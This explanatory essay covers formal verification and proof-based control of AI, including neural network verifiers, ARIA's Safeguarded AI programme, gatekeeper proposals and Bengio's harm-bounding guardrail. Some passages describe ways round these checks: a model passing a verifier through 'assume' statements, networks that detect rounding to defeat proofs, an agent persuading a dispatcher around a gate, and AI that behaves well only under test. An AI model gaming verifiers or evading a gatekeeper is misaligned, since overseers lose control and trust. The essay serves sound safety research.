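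### Pushing ranges through a neural network

That kind of error comes from a neural network, which has no readable lines of code. A network consists of layers of units. Each unit adds up its inputs, multiplied by weights learned in training, and usually applies a function such as ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. A verifier can start with a range for each input and calculate, layer by layer, the range of values each unit could produce.

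Suppose a network computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where x₁ is between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ is between 0 and 0.2. The difference ranges from 0.2, when x₁ is 0.4 and x₂ is 0.2, to 0.6, when x₁ is 0.6 and x₂ is 0. It is always positive, so ReLU leaves it unchanged. This short calculation proves that the output is positive for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range.

The same method does badly on ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), with x between 0 and 1. The output is always 0, but the method calculates a separate range of [0, 1] for each of the two units and does not track that they are always equal. The ranges allow one unit to be 0 while the other is 1, so the method can only place the output in [−1, 1]. If the specification requires an output of at most 0.5, the verifier has to return "unknown", even though the network meets the requirement.

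A failed proof is therefore not evidence of danger. Showing that this network violates its specification would require a counterexample, an input for which the output is above 0.5, and none exists. A rule that requires proof would still exclude the network until someone found a better proof method.

Splitting the input range tightens the bound. If x is between 0 and 0.5, both units lie in [0, 0.5], and if x is between 0.5 and 1, both lie in [0.5, 1]. In either half the output can't exceed 0.5, which completes the proof. With n equal pieces the bound falls to 1/n, but it never reaches 0.

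The verifier can also tighten its bounds by keeping formulas instead of ranges. For x between 0 and 1, both units equal x, so the output is x − x = 0. If x can be anywhere from −1 to 1, ReLU has a bend at 0, so the verifier encloses it between two straight lines, (x + 1)/2 above and αx below, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The output is then at most (x + 1)/2 − αx. Choosing α = ½ makes this bound ½ for every x, compared with 1 from simple ranges. If ½ is still too loose, the verifier can treat positive and negative x as separate cases. Both units equal x when x is positive and 0 when x is negative, so the output is 0 in both cases.

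α,β-CROWN, the most successful current verifier, combines these techniques and runs them on graphics processors. Splitting cases can take a very long time, however, because every unit that might be on either side of its bend can double the number of cases. For 300 units there could be 2³⁰⁰ of them, or about 10⁹⁰. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, in *Clip-and-Verify*, describe the problem as NP-complete, which means that no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case.

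### From collision avoidance to image recognition

A classic test for verifiers comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Engineers trained 45 small networks to replace a very large table of advice. Each network has 300 ReLU units, five inputs that describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and five outputs, one for each advisory. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used these networks to test an early verifier, Reluplex, on ten properties. One was that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

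Some of these checks originally took days, and others never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the competition still uses the same 186 problems but now allows 116 seconds for each. Proving all ten properties would not show that the aircraft never collide, because the properties describe only which output a network gives for which input. They include no world model of how the aircraft move or whether they follow the advice.

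The annual competition's rules set a burden of proof. A tool gains 10 points for correctly proving a property or finding a counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and gets nothing for "unknown". Under the release formula from drug regulation, B/(B + L), a guess raises the expected score only if its chance of being wrong is below 10/160, or 6.25 per cent. When two tools disagree, the one reporting a violation must supply a counterexample, which the organisers check by running the network on it. Without a valid counterexample, the property counts as proved.

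This arrangement can reward a false claim of safety if no rival finds the counterexample. SobolBox, for instance, runs a network on many sample inputs, searches for extreme outputs, and reports a property as proved if the extremes it finds don't violate it. Its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound". Some benchmarks guard against this by including networks with hidden counterexamples known to the benchmark's designers. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) would eventually like every tool to produce a proof that others can check.

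α,β-CROWN won in 2025 after settling 2,575 problems in the main part of the competition, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. It won again in July 2026 against twelve other tools, with 3,373 problems in the main part. Ladner and colleagues' list of benchmarks gives an idea of the range:

| Network | Parameters (learned weights) | Inputs that can vary | What the verifier has to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
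| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 | Reworded sentences stay in the same class |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Suitable advice in a given situation |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Small changes to a picture don't change its label |
| Image generators | 500,000–68 million | 5 | The generated car is at the requested distance |
| VGGNet-16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | Changes to some or all pixels don't change the label |

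The table lists networks that researchers entered as challenges, and tools can't necessarily verify all of them. Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. The image generators are large but have only five inputs, and the easiest VGGNet-16 problems change a single pixel. The vision transformers, which use the same basic design as chatbots, are tiny by comparison because their designers expected anything bigger to be too hard to verify.

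Many problems remain undecided even for networks trained to make verification easier. In one case, researchers gave the verifier α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 pictures. The network labelled 85.37 per cent of the unaltered pictures correctly. For 60.28 per cent of all the pictures, the verifier proved that the label stays correct however someone changes the pixels, by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255. It ran out of time on another 14.33 per cent, so the true share of pictures on which the network resists such changes is between 60.28 and 74.61 per cent. A seller could advertise the higher figure if claims stood until refuted, but only the lower one if buyers required proof.

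The sentence classifier is the closest of these to a safety check on a chatbot. In one version, it recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. Researchers reword a question in many ways, and a language model converts each wording into 30 numbers, which define a point. They draw the smallest box that contains these points, and the verifier tries to prove that the classifier gives the right answer for every point in the box. But the proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers, and a new wording may fall outside the box.

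### Proofs that fail on real hardware

Many verifiers treat arithmetic as exact, but computers round. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 equals 0 if the computer works from left to right, because the format cannot represent 100,000,001. If it subtracts first, the result is 1. Graphics processors add long lists of numbers in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on two machines.

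Attila Szász, Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity showed in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) that rounding can invalidate a proof. They built networks that detect how the computer rounds and change their behaviour in response. Such a network can meet its specification in exact arithmetic but violate it on the machine that runs it. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. A network is unlikely to behave this way by accident, but the finding matters when the network's supplier benefits from its approval.

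Rounding also causes problems without a deliberate attack. In the 2025 competition, the organisers found counterexamples that violated the specification on one machine but not on another. They scored the competition twice, once strictly and once accepting counterexamples that came within a millionth of violating the specification. One tool, SobolBox, had 55 wrong results under the strict rule and 437 under the looser one. For 2026, the organisers decided that a counterexample must violate the specification exactly to overturn another tool's proof.

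The seL4 team dealt with a similar gap between theory and machine by extending their proof from C to machine code. The equivalent for a neural network would be a proof about its rounded outputs on particular hardware. Szász and colleagues argue that such a proof takes far more computation.

### Proofs based on what a network has learned

Some researchers try to shorten proofs by first working out how a network does its task. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained small transformers to pick out the largest of several numbers, then set out to prove how often the networks were right.

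The simplest proof is to run the network on every input. For four numbers from 0 to 63, that takes about 17 million runs, but for twenty numbers it would take about 10³⁶. Knowing how the networks work lets a researcher cover a huge group of inputs at once. The networks give most weight to the largest number and copy it to the output. The researcher can use a network's parameters to bound how much weight the smaller numbers could receive, then check that the copying still works.

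Gross and colleagues compared 102 versions of such a proof on networks trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs depended on a better understanding of the mechanism, and a more accurate understanding gave a stronger guarantee. The main obstacle was patternless noise in the parameters. In practice much of it cancels out, but a short proof has to assume that the errors all push in the worst direction, as happens when ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is bounded using simple ranges. Over several steps, this can make the guarantee too weak to be useful.

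*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, by Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues, applied the idea to networks that combine two ways of reordering five objects. There are 120 such reorderings, so there are 14,400 possible pairs. The proof took a third of the time needed to check every pair and guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks.

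The networks in these results are far smaller than frontier models. Kimi K2, an openly available language model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGGNet-16. The tasks also had a correct answer for every input, so accuracy was easy to define. Nobody has an equally precise definition of a harmless answer to an arbitrary question. Even with one, a bound on average accuracy would still allow rare disasters.

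### When AI writes the proofs

For ordinary software, AI has made proofs much easier to produce, and a simple program can still check them. The seL4 team used Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant designed so that users need to trust only a small part of its code. A separate small program can recheck its proofs. So it doesn't matter whether an expert, a student or an unreliable language model wrote a proof. A wrong proof fails the check, and the model can try again.

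*A benchmark for vericoding* (September 2025), by Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues, tested how often language models could write programs with proofs from thousands of formal specifications. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of the problems in Dafny, a language with a largely automatic verifier, 44 per cent in Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, and 27 per cent in Lean, a proof assistant that automates less of the work. The problems differed between languages, so these rates aren't exactly comparable. On an older set of Dafny problems that supplied the program and asked only for the proof, the success rate had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in about a year. Models have improved considerably since then, so current rates are probably higher, but most of these problems are far smaller than a microkernel.

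The check has to be strict about what counts as a proof. Dafny, for example, accepts a statement without proof if the programmer writes "assume" before it. A model rewarded for passing the verifier could use this to get any statement accepted, unless the check rejects such assumptions.

Researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to create a verifier called Vibecheck in two months. It took second place in the 2026 neural network verification competition, which shows that AI-written code can compete with tools that specialists have developed for years. This doesn't establish that Vibecheck is sound, because a bug could make it report a proof that doesn't exist. If it produced proofs that a small checker could verify, users would no longer have to trust Vibecheck's code.

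As proofs become easier to produce and funders such as Britain's research agency ARIA support verified software, the difficulty shifts to writing the right specification. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a request to find the elements that two lists have in common. GPT-4 wrote a specification in Dafny requiring that every element of the result appear in both lists and that the result contain no duplicates. Expert reviewers rated it "strong". Yet a program that always returns an empty list satisfies both conditions, and a verifier would correctly approve it. The specification should also have required every common element to appear in the result.

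An automated test found the mistake by checking the specification against an example with a known answer. For instance, the common elements of the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4 are 2 and 3. The specification should accept that answer and reject altered versions of it, but GPT-4's specification also accepts an empty list, so it is too weak. The test depends on someone knowing the right answer and choosing alterations that expose such errors.

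Only the user can provide that knowledge. If someone asks a program to "remove duplicates" from 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, they may want to keep one 2 or remove both, and a verifier cannot determine which they meant. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped develop, looks for inputs for which several AI-written programs give different outputs and asks the user which output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, this raised the proportion of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40 to 84 per cent. The tasks were small benchmark problems whose right answers a person can recognise at a glance.

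Training AI to write specifications is harder than training it to write code. A developer can easily run generated code on thousands of tests and reward the model for passing. *AuXSpec* (2026) points out that a formal specification in Lean often can't be run this way. Earlier researchers therefore turned each test into a theorem that a person or program had to prove, which took too much work to provide feedback on a large scale.

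## The gatekeeper proposal and the British Safeguarded AI programme

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro propose using small proof checkers, like the one that can recheck seL4's proofs, to control AI systems much more capable than people. Tegmark and Omohundro expect such systems to be expert hackers and manipulators, so nobody could rely on their promises or their behavior in tests. But even the most intelligent machine can't prove a false theorem, and one checker the paper cites has only 300 lines of code. An untrusted AI could therefore write programs and plans for people to use, as long as it also proved that they met requirements people had set, and as long as it didn't write the checker.

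### Hardware that runs only certified code

Tegmark and Omohundro build on proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. A program comes with a proof that it will meet certain specifications, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. The original applications were modest, such as type safety, which stops a program from treating one kind of data as another. Tegmark and Omohundro want the proofs to cover far bigger claims and the check to be built into hardware. AI chips would not run code that lacked the required proof. Similar devices would control drones, laboratories and chip factories, and further rules, such as a voting procedure, would govern changes to the requirements.

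In one of their examples, terrorists use AI to design a deadly virus, have a laboratory make its DNA and spread it with drones. Under the proposal, the design program would reject the virus, and the chips wouldn't run a design program that lacked a certificate. The DNA machine would require proof that its product was safe, and the drones wouldn't take off without a proof of their own.

Tegmark and Omohundro compare this with the FDA's approval of drugs, which also places the burden of proof on the developer. Enforcement differs because a company can break the law and sell an unapproved drug, whereas a chip of this kind wouldn't run the code.

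### Is proof the only path?

The paper's subtitle calls this "the only path to controllable AGI". The argument starts from Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem of 1929, which implies that any statement true in every situation consistent with a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Tegmark and Omohundro reason that computers have a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may well find it.

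The theorem supports a weaker conclusion than this. Suppose a set of axioms describes a lock but doesn't specify how strong its steel is. The axioms are consistent with a lock that snaps and with one that holds, so nobody can prove from them that the lock will hold. The proof is missing because the description is incomplete, and the real lock may still be perfectly strong.

The argument does work for a computer that the axioms describe completely, because someone could in principle prove its safety by checking every state. But the proof may be far too long for anyone to find, and a computer without a known proof may still have no flaw for even a superintelligent attacker to exploit.

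The remaining argument is about who should have the burden of proof. Tegmark and Omohundro distinguish a world that merely turns out to be safe from one in which people have good reason to be confident that it is. They point out that a clever adversary can manufacture evidence. A system may behave well to pass a test and badly afterwards, whereas a valid proof doesn't depend on how the system behaved when tested. They conclude that anyone who favours another approach should explain in detail how it guarantees success. That demand is reasonable, but it also applies to their own proposal, much of which depends on technology that they admit doesn't exist yet.

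### Guaranteed safe AI and its three scales

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which Tegmark and Omohundro co-wrote with Russell, Yoshua Bengio and others, sets a standard short of certainty. A system counts as guaranteed safe if a verifier has produced a quantitative guarantee of its safety from a world model and a specification. The guarantee may be a proof, a bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate that approaches the right answer with more computing time. Bengio has his own proposal for bounding the probability of harm.

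Dalrymple and colleagues add conditions on what goes into the guarantee. The specification has to express how much risk society accepts, ideally after public deliberation. The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, if possible, err on the side of caution.

In their formal version, the specification takes the system's strategy and the world model and returns a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability of avoiding harm. The verifier calculates or estimates this number, and the system passes if the result lies in a permitted range. For each state and action, the world model can return a set of probability distributions instead of one, which allows for cases in which nobody knows the right probabilities. If engineers know only that a part fails between one and five times in a thousand, the verifier must ensure that the system passes for every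 failure rate in that range.

The paper grades each of the components on a scale of its own:

| Component | Weak | Intermediate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (levels 0 to 5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 4: models proved to agree with the laws of physics |
| Specification (0 to 7) | 1: human judges follow their intuitions | 3: hand-written rules for a few easily defined properties | 6: hand-written rules for safety in general |
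| Verifier (0 to 10) | 1: improvised tests | 8: automated testing with a known limit on what it has missed | 9: a limit that the true probability of failure can't exceed |

The top levels are more extreme. A level 5 guarantee needs no world model because it holds in every possible world, a level 7 specification covers everything people might want in any context, and a level 10 proof is short enough for a person to read. Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above.

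A high score on one scale doesn't make up for a low score on another. A level 10 proof based on a level 1 world model would be a flawless proof about a simulator that nobody understands. The paper does allow a system to mix levels, for example by combining a rigorous model of its sensors with a looser one of the people around it.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't provide this kind of assurance. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of release. They also mention that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. Better materials and inspections presumably helped as well. But an engineer can calculate whether a new bridge will hold before anyone drives over it, and Dalrymple and colleagues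 want the same for AI.

### One action at the gate

The town in the earlier grid example draws 90 MW over three lines that can carry 50 MW each, and a sensor reports that one line is overheating. The AI agent again proposes to switch that line off. This time a gatekeeper stands between the agent and the switches, and lets a command through only if it comes with the required guarantee.

People have already had to decide which of the agent's outputs need a certificate. If only switching commands need one, the agent can still send messages to a dispatcher, and might persuade the dispatcher to do something the gatekeeper would have refused.

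The specification could be an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, an example given in Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for the British programme. Suppose the town defines harm as a blackout within the next hour, and allows an action to raise its probability by at most 1 in 10,000. Someone has to choose that number on behalf of everyone who would lose power, and also choose the one-hour period, which leaves out any damage the overheating line might cause next week.

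The world model then predicts what the switch would do. Suppose each healthy line has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing within the hour. With the hot line off, losing either of the others would put 90 MW on a single line and black out the town, so the risk is about 2 in 10,000. This assumes that the two lines fail independently, which they wouldn't if they hung from the same pylons, so an engineer has to judge whether the assumption is true.

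If the agent does nothing, a blackout requires two lines to fail. Let a be the probability that the hot line fails within the hour. The risk of doing nothing is then about 2a in 10,000, and the switch raises it by about

2(1 − a) in 10,000

If the sensor is right, *a* may be close to 1, and the switch adds almost no risk. If the sensor is faulty, *a* is close to 0, and the switch adds a risk of 2 in 10,000, which is twice the limit. Engineers who don't trust the sensor will let *a* take any value from 0 to 1, so the verifier must use the worst case and can't certify the switch. The switch would have passed if the engineers had been willing to say that *a* was at least one half.

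Suppose the agent tries again and proposes to start a local generator that supplies 40 MW before switching the line off. The two remaining lines would carry 50 MW between them, and either could carry that load alone. A blackout would now happen only if both lines failed, or if the generator and one line failed. If the generator has a 1 per cent chance of failing within the hour, the total risk is about 2 in a million. The extra risk can't be more than the total, so the plan is well within the limit.

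For such a small example, the calculation itself can serve as the certificate. A real grid has too many possible states for that, so Ammann wants AI to search for more compact certificates. One type is a formula that gives every state of the grid a danger score. The score must never be negative, must be at least 1 in any blackout, and must never rise on average from one moment to the next according to the world model. If the score starts at 0.00001, the probability of a blackout can't be more than 0.00001, because otherwise the average would have had to rise. The formula may be very hard to find, but the checker only has to confirm that it meets these conditions.

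People still have to trust the checker and be sure that the certificate applies to the actual grid. If both are sound, the gatekeeper sends the commands to the generator and the switch.

Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend monitoring the system for signs that the world model is wrong, such as power flows that differ from the prediction. If the monitor finds any, control passes to a backup. The backup must be able to bring the system to a safe state, because switching everything off isn't always an option, just as it wouldn't be in a moving car. For the town, the backup might be a simple program that disconnects a few large factories before the lines overload. It needs its own guarantee, which has to rest on weaker assumptions because the backup takes over when the main model has failed. Engineers have to decide how large a discrepancy triggers the switch to the backup, and the town has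 to decide which factories lose power first.

A limit on the risk from each action also isn't enough without a limit on the total. An agent that added 1 in 10,000 to the risk every hour would obey the rule each time, but after 1,000 hours it would have exposed the town to a nearly 10 per cent chance of an extra blackout. Comparing an action with doing nothing can also permit very dangerous actions. If a storm has already made a blackout 40 per cent likely, an action that leaves it 40 per cent likely passes. This may be right in an emergency, but many towns would want a person to make that decision.

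### Proofs about a model of the world

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a program that about a million software developers use to test their code. He likes formal verification but argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches the world. He would rather spend the effort working out directly what could go wrong. NASA's engineers, for instance, used formal verification on software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They could prove properties of the code, but nobody proved that the rover would land safely, which also depended on the parachute, the wind and the ground.

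Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Omohundro and Ben Goldhaber, reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world. A world model makes these assumptions explicit, so that regulators and others can challenge them. The model can also include its own uncertainty, so that a poor model leads to a weak guarantee instead of a false one. They add that an AI could seriously threaten humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably. If the world is predictable enough for that, they argue, it should be possible to build a good enough model of it.

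Tests also rely on assumptions, but a test drive takes place on a real road, with potholes that nobody thought to model, while a proof covers only what the modellers included. A verifier that allows for uncertainty by considering every possibility may also never approve anything useful, as happened with the unreliable sensor. And an AI could understand the world very accurately in a form that people can't read or check. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty for models of human behaviour, where they think more accurate models may be less clear.

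Biology shows how large the gap can be. Tegmark and Omohundro want programs for designing biological molecules to produce only those that are provably safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since scientists don't yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. A notable 2022 simulation by researchers at the University of Illinois covered 20 minutes in the life of an artificially simple bacterial cell. A human body has tens of trillions of far more complicated cells, and simulating it would also require knowing their starting state. Scientists at Google and Harvard needed 1.4 million gigabytes to record the structure of one cubic millimetre of human brain.

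The guaranteed safe AI paper also proposes something more modest, a DNA machine that provably can't make certain pathogens. This needs no model of the human body. The machine could compare every order with a list of dangerous sequences and refuse any that contained a long enough match, but a new virus that wasn't on the list would pass. It could instead make only sequences from an approved list, which would stop the new virus but also any new medicine. It is feasible to prove that the machine follows either list, but this wouldn't prove that its products are safe.

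Incomplete knowledge of physics is a smaller obstacle to proving safety than incomplete knowledge of biology. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who worried that a proof of safety might become irrelevant the next time physicists revised their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories are already accurate for everyday conditions, and that the specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. They concede that even a perfect theory of physics wouldn't be enough to determine whether a molecule is poisonous, because this also depends on what is in human cells.

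Engineers can sometimes prove what a physical system will do without simulating it. Suppose a weight slides without friction on a spring of stiffness k, with total energy E. Energy is conserved, so the weight can never move further than √(2E/k) from its resting point. With 2 joules of energy and a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, the limit is 20 centimetres, however long the weight keeps moving. Someone who wants a provable machine can choose parts with limits like this, but nobody can redesign the human body in the same way.

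People's behaviour is also hard to predict, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model instead list everything a person might do, and that the system be required to be safe in every case. This works well for the grid, where the model can allow for any demand between 0 and 100 MW without predicting how much electricity people will use. The approach works badly for a chatbot because someone might react to almost any sentence by doing something terrible, and a verifier that had to allow for every reaction would block all of the chatbot's output.

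### Which machine is the proof about?

Dalrymple and colleagues hope that certificates will let companies and countries that don't trust each other check each other's systems. Anyone can check a proof's logic, but a customer who receives a proof about an AI service can't see whether the company is running the system that the proof describes. Ammann lists this as an open problem and also wants ways to check proofs without revealing trade secrets.

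The problem is even harder for physical devices. One of Tegmark and Omohundro's examples of provable hardware is a lock that opens only with the right key. A proof would need to cover picks, drills, heat and wear, and someone would have to make sure the factory had built the lock exactly as designed. Even computer chips can behave in ways that a proof leaves out. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads the same memory cells so often that it changes the contents of neighbouring cells, which it has no permission to access.

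Tegmark and Omohundro propose a network of sensors that detect tampering and then erase the device's secret keys. They recognise that this would let attackers disable the device by setting off the sensors. They present the theory of provable hardware, including locks, as an open challenge for researchers.

### Can certified AI compete?

Language models are also far too big for current verifiers. Tegmark and Omohundro would avoid this problem by not deploying neural networks, at least in the most powerful systems. In their view, a neural network's advantage is its ability to learn, and an ordinary program can then do what it has learned just as fast. AI would extract what the network has learned and rewrite it as code that a verifier can check.

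Hatfield-Dodds doubts that ordinary software will match machine learning at what machine learning does best. The researchers who extracted proofs from small transformers have so far done so only for tasks such as finding the largest of several numbers. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves worry that a machine could not turn all its knowledge into code until it had human-level intelligence, which might be too late.

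The gatekeeper avoids part of this objection. It checks the actions the AI proposes, so the AI itself can be arbitrarily large and opaque. Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well. Similarly, describing how a power grid works may be easier than explaining how a skilled controller runs it. This helps only where the rules are simple, and even there the gatekeeper takes time and rejects some good actions.

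Hatfield-Dodds also objects to the idea that people could avoid the danger by building only tools that give advice. With a few lines of code, a user can turn such a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and sending the answer to a robot. A gate on the robot would still stop a dangerous command, but every robot would need a gate that its owner could not or would not remove.

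### What ARIA set out to do in 2024

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government agency that funds high-risk research, tried to put these ideas into practice through its Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* puts the budget at £59 million. The programme's first director was David Dalrymple, the lead author of the guaranteed safe AI paper. ARIA wanted AI to have the kind of safety guarantees that people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

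In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) planned the programme around three common doubts. Some people think nobody can define safety for a real system, so one group of researchers would build software that let experts without mathematical training define it for systems such as power grids. Others think certified AI could never compete, so a machine-learning team would train a controller with proven safety limits to outperform uncertified ones in simulation. The third doubt was whether anyone would use certified AI, so trial projects would try to get an organisation to use it. Dalrymple hoped for a convincing demonstration in at least one narrow field where full adoption would be worth billions of pounds.

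Dalrymple also hoped to change what governments and companies believed. Using the most powerful AI only behind a gatekeeper would mean giving up some of its benefits for years, and nobody wants to do that while rivals carry on. He used a simple game-theory model to work out when governments and companies might agree to this restriction. The result depended on how long the restriction would last and how much of unrestricted AI's economic value certified AI could provide in the meantime. He put the current perceived figures at 30 years and 3 per cent, which would give the players no reason to cooperate. If scientists came to believe that less than 15 years and more than 5 per cent was realistic, it would be rational for each player to cooperate as long as the others did. He thought the true figures after a successful programme might be 10 years and 20 per cent. All of these numbers are his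 own assumptions.

### The change of course

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme, shortly before the deadline for applications. ARIA had planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit organisation, and had paid for up to five teams to prepare proposals. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple recalls telling colleagues that he would more likely than not choose none of them. Recent AI models had all been more capable than he expected, and he now thought AI companies would soon develop many of the necessary abilities anyway. When a colleague asked why they didn't stop immediately, they decided to do so.

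ARIA later dropped a planned second round of grants for physical systems such as power grids and supply chains, but let existing projects finish. The team on one of these projects had interviewed more than 80 people who work in the supply of medicines and built mathematical models of how it operates. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director.

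In the May 2026 thesis, Ammann confirms that the £18 million went to the software tools instead, and judges that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become "less likely". The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Ammann still hopes to move on to power grids, medical devices and other physical systems, but the programme ends in 2027.

### Feasibility, politics and timing

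The cancellation doesn't show that the gatekeeper fails, because ARIA never ran the experiment. It stopped before choosing the machine-learning team that would have tried to train a controller both certified and competitive. Dalrymple expected to reject all the applicants, but the reason he gave was the project's falling value, not weak proposals. So the main technical claim of 2024 is still neither confirmed nor refuted.

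His reason for stopping is more convincing for some parts of the work than for others. AI companies have a strong incentive to make their models better at writing code and proofs, and the models have improved quickly. The companies have less incentive to produce world models that outside experts can audit, or to find out how much risk of a blackout a town will accept. Ammann seems to share this view. She expects that as proofs become easier to produce, people will have to focus on the specifications and assumptions, and the programme is paying for tools that help them find mistakes there. She also lists as an open question whether AI models will remain steerable until 2030, which matters most if the models help to write the specifications.

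The choice of cybersecurity provides some indirect evidence about feasibility. ARIA cites urgency, since AI is making cyberattacks easier, and Dalrymple adds that results come faster in software than in physical systems. But verification had already achieved its best results in this field, with seL4 and DARPA's protected helicopter. A rule that nobody may enter a computer without a valid password is fairly easy to write down, and no one has to model a human body. If the new projects succeed, they will show that AI can help produce such proofs with much less effort, but not that anyone can write an adequate world model for a hospital or an economy.

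Politics and timing account for more of the change. The original plan assumed that developers might let people use the most dangerous AI models only through a gatekeeper. ARIA now considers that hypothesis falsified. Once a developer publishes a model, anyone with enough computers can run it without the gatekeeper. Fast progress also makes the bargain in Dalrymple's game less attractive, since every year of restraint means giving up more. Both problems would exist even if certified AI worked perfectly.

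These problems apply to a worldwide rule, but a local one doesn't need international agreement. The company that owns the town's switches can demand a certificate for every command, whatever other people do with their AI models. Tegmark and Omohundro's chips were supposed to extend this power to the whole world, but somebody would have to persuade or force every chip maker to take part.

ARIA now invites teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs of its most important properties, under clearly stated assumptions about what attackers can do. The teams will work in eight-week cycles. The burden of proof is on the builders, but ARIA doesn't rely on the proofs alone, so a separate group of hackers will attack each result.

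One product Dalrymple has suggested is a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly send their commands over the internet. It would do a different job from the gatekeeper. In the town, it could stop an intruder from sending commands to the switches, but it would let through a command from the agent, sent with valid credentials, to switch off the wrong line.

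## Bengio's proposal to bound the probability of harm

To stop a valid but disastrous command, a guardrail has to predict what the command will do. Under ARIA's original plan, experts would have written the world model used for this prediction. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI paper, wants an AI to learn the model from data instead. More than one theory usually fits the data, so his guardrail keeps many that do. It estimates how likely an action is to cause harm under each theory, and rejects the action if a cautious estimate exceeds a limit. This bounds the probability of harm without ruling harm out, and the bound holds only with high probability.

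### Three theories about one switch

Suppose the town's agent again proposes to switch off the overheating line, and three theories fit the records so far:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Predicted chance of a blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Sound lines: the other two lines are in good order | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| Weak pylons: both lines hang from the same ageing pylons | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Wrong ratings: each line can carry only 40 MW, not 50 | 0.01 | 0.9 |

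The guardrail calculates the probabilities in the middle column using Bayes' rule. It multiplies each theory's prior by the probability of the data under that theory, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Let the limit be 0.05, which is far laxer than a real town would want but keeps the arithmetic simple. The weighted average of the three predictions is

0.90 × 0.001 + 0.09 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.0117

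so a guardrail that uses the average lets the switch through. The worst case over all three theories is 0.9, which blocks it. The worst case over the two likeliest is 0.02, which permits it.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. A vote goes wrong if that member is in the minority. Listening only to the most worried member avoids this, but then one member with a far-fetched theory can veto everything, so the rule must account for how plausible each theory is.

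Who bears the burden of proof depends on which theories the guardrail counts. The wrong-ratings theory now has a probability of 1 per cent. If the guardrail uses the average, it allows the switch unless someone who fears a blackout finds enough evidence to raise that figure to about 5.3 per cent. If it takes the worst case over every theory with a probability of at least 0.4 per cent, it blocks the switch unless someone who wants the switch finds enough evidence to push the figure below 0.4 per cent.

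### Why the bound holds

The simplest result assumes that the observations are independent draws from a source that never changes. The probability of the true theory then approaches 1 as data accumulate, if its prior wasn't zero. The guardrail multiplies each theory's probability by the chance of harm that theory predicts, and it adopts the prediction of the theory with the largest product. Bengio and colleagues prove that, after enough data, the true chance of harm is no higher than this prediction. In the example, the products are 0.0009, 0.0018 and 0.009, so the guardrail adopts the wrong-ratings theory's prediction and blocks the switch.

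The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough. The records of a power grid also aren't independent draws, because demand today depends on demand yesterday and on what the agent did.

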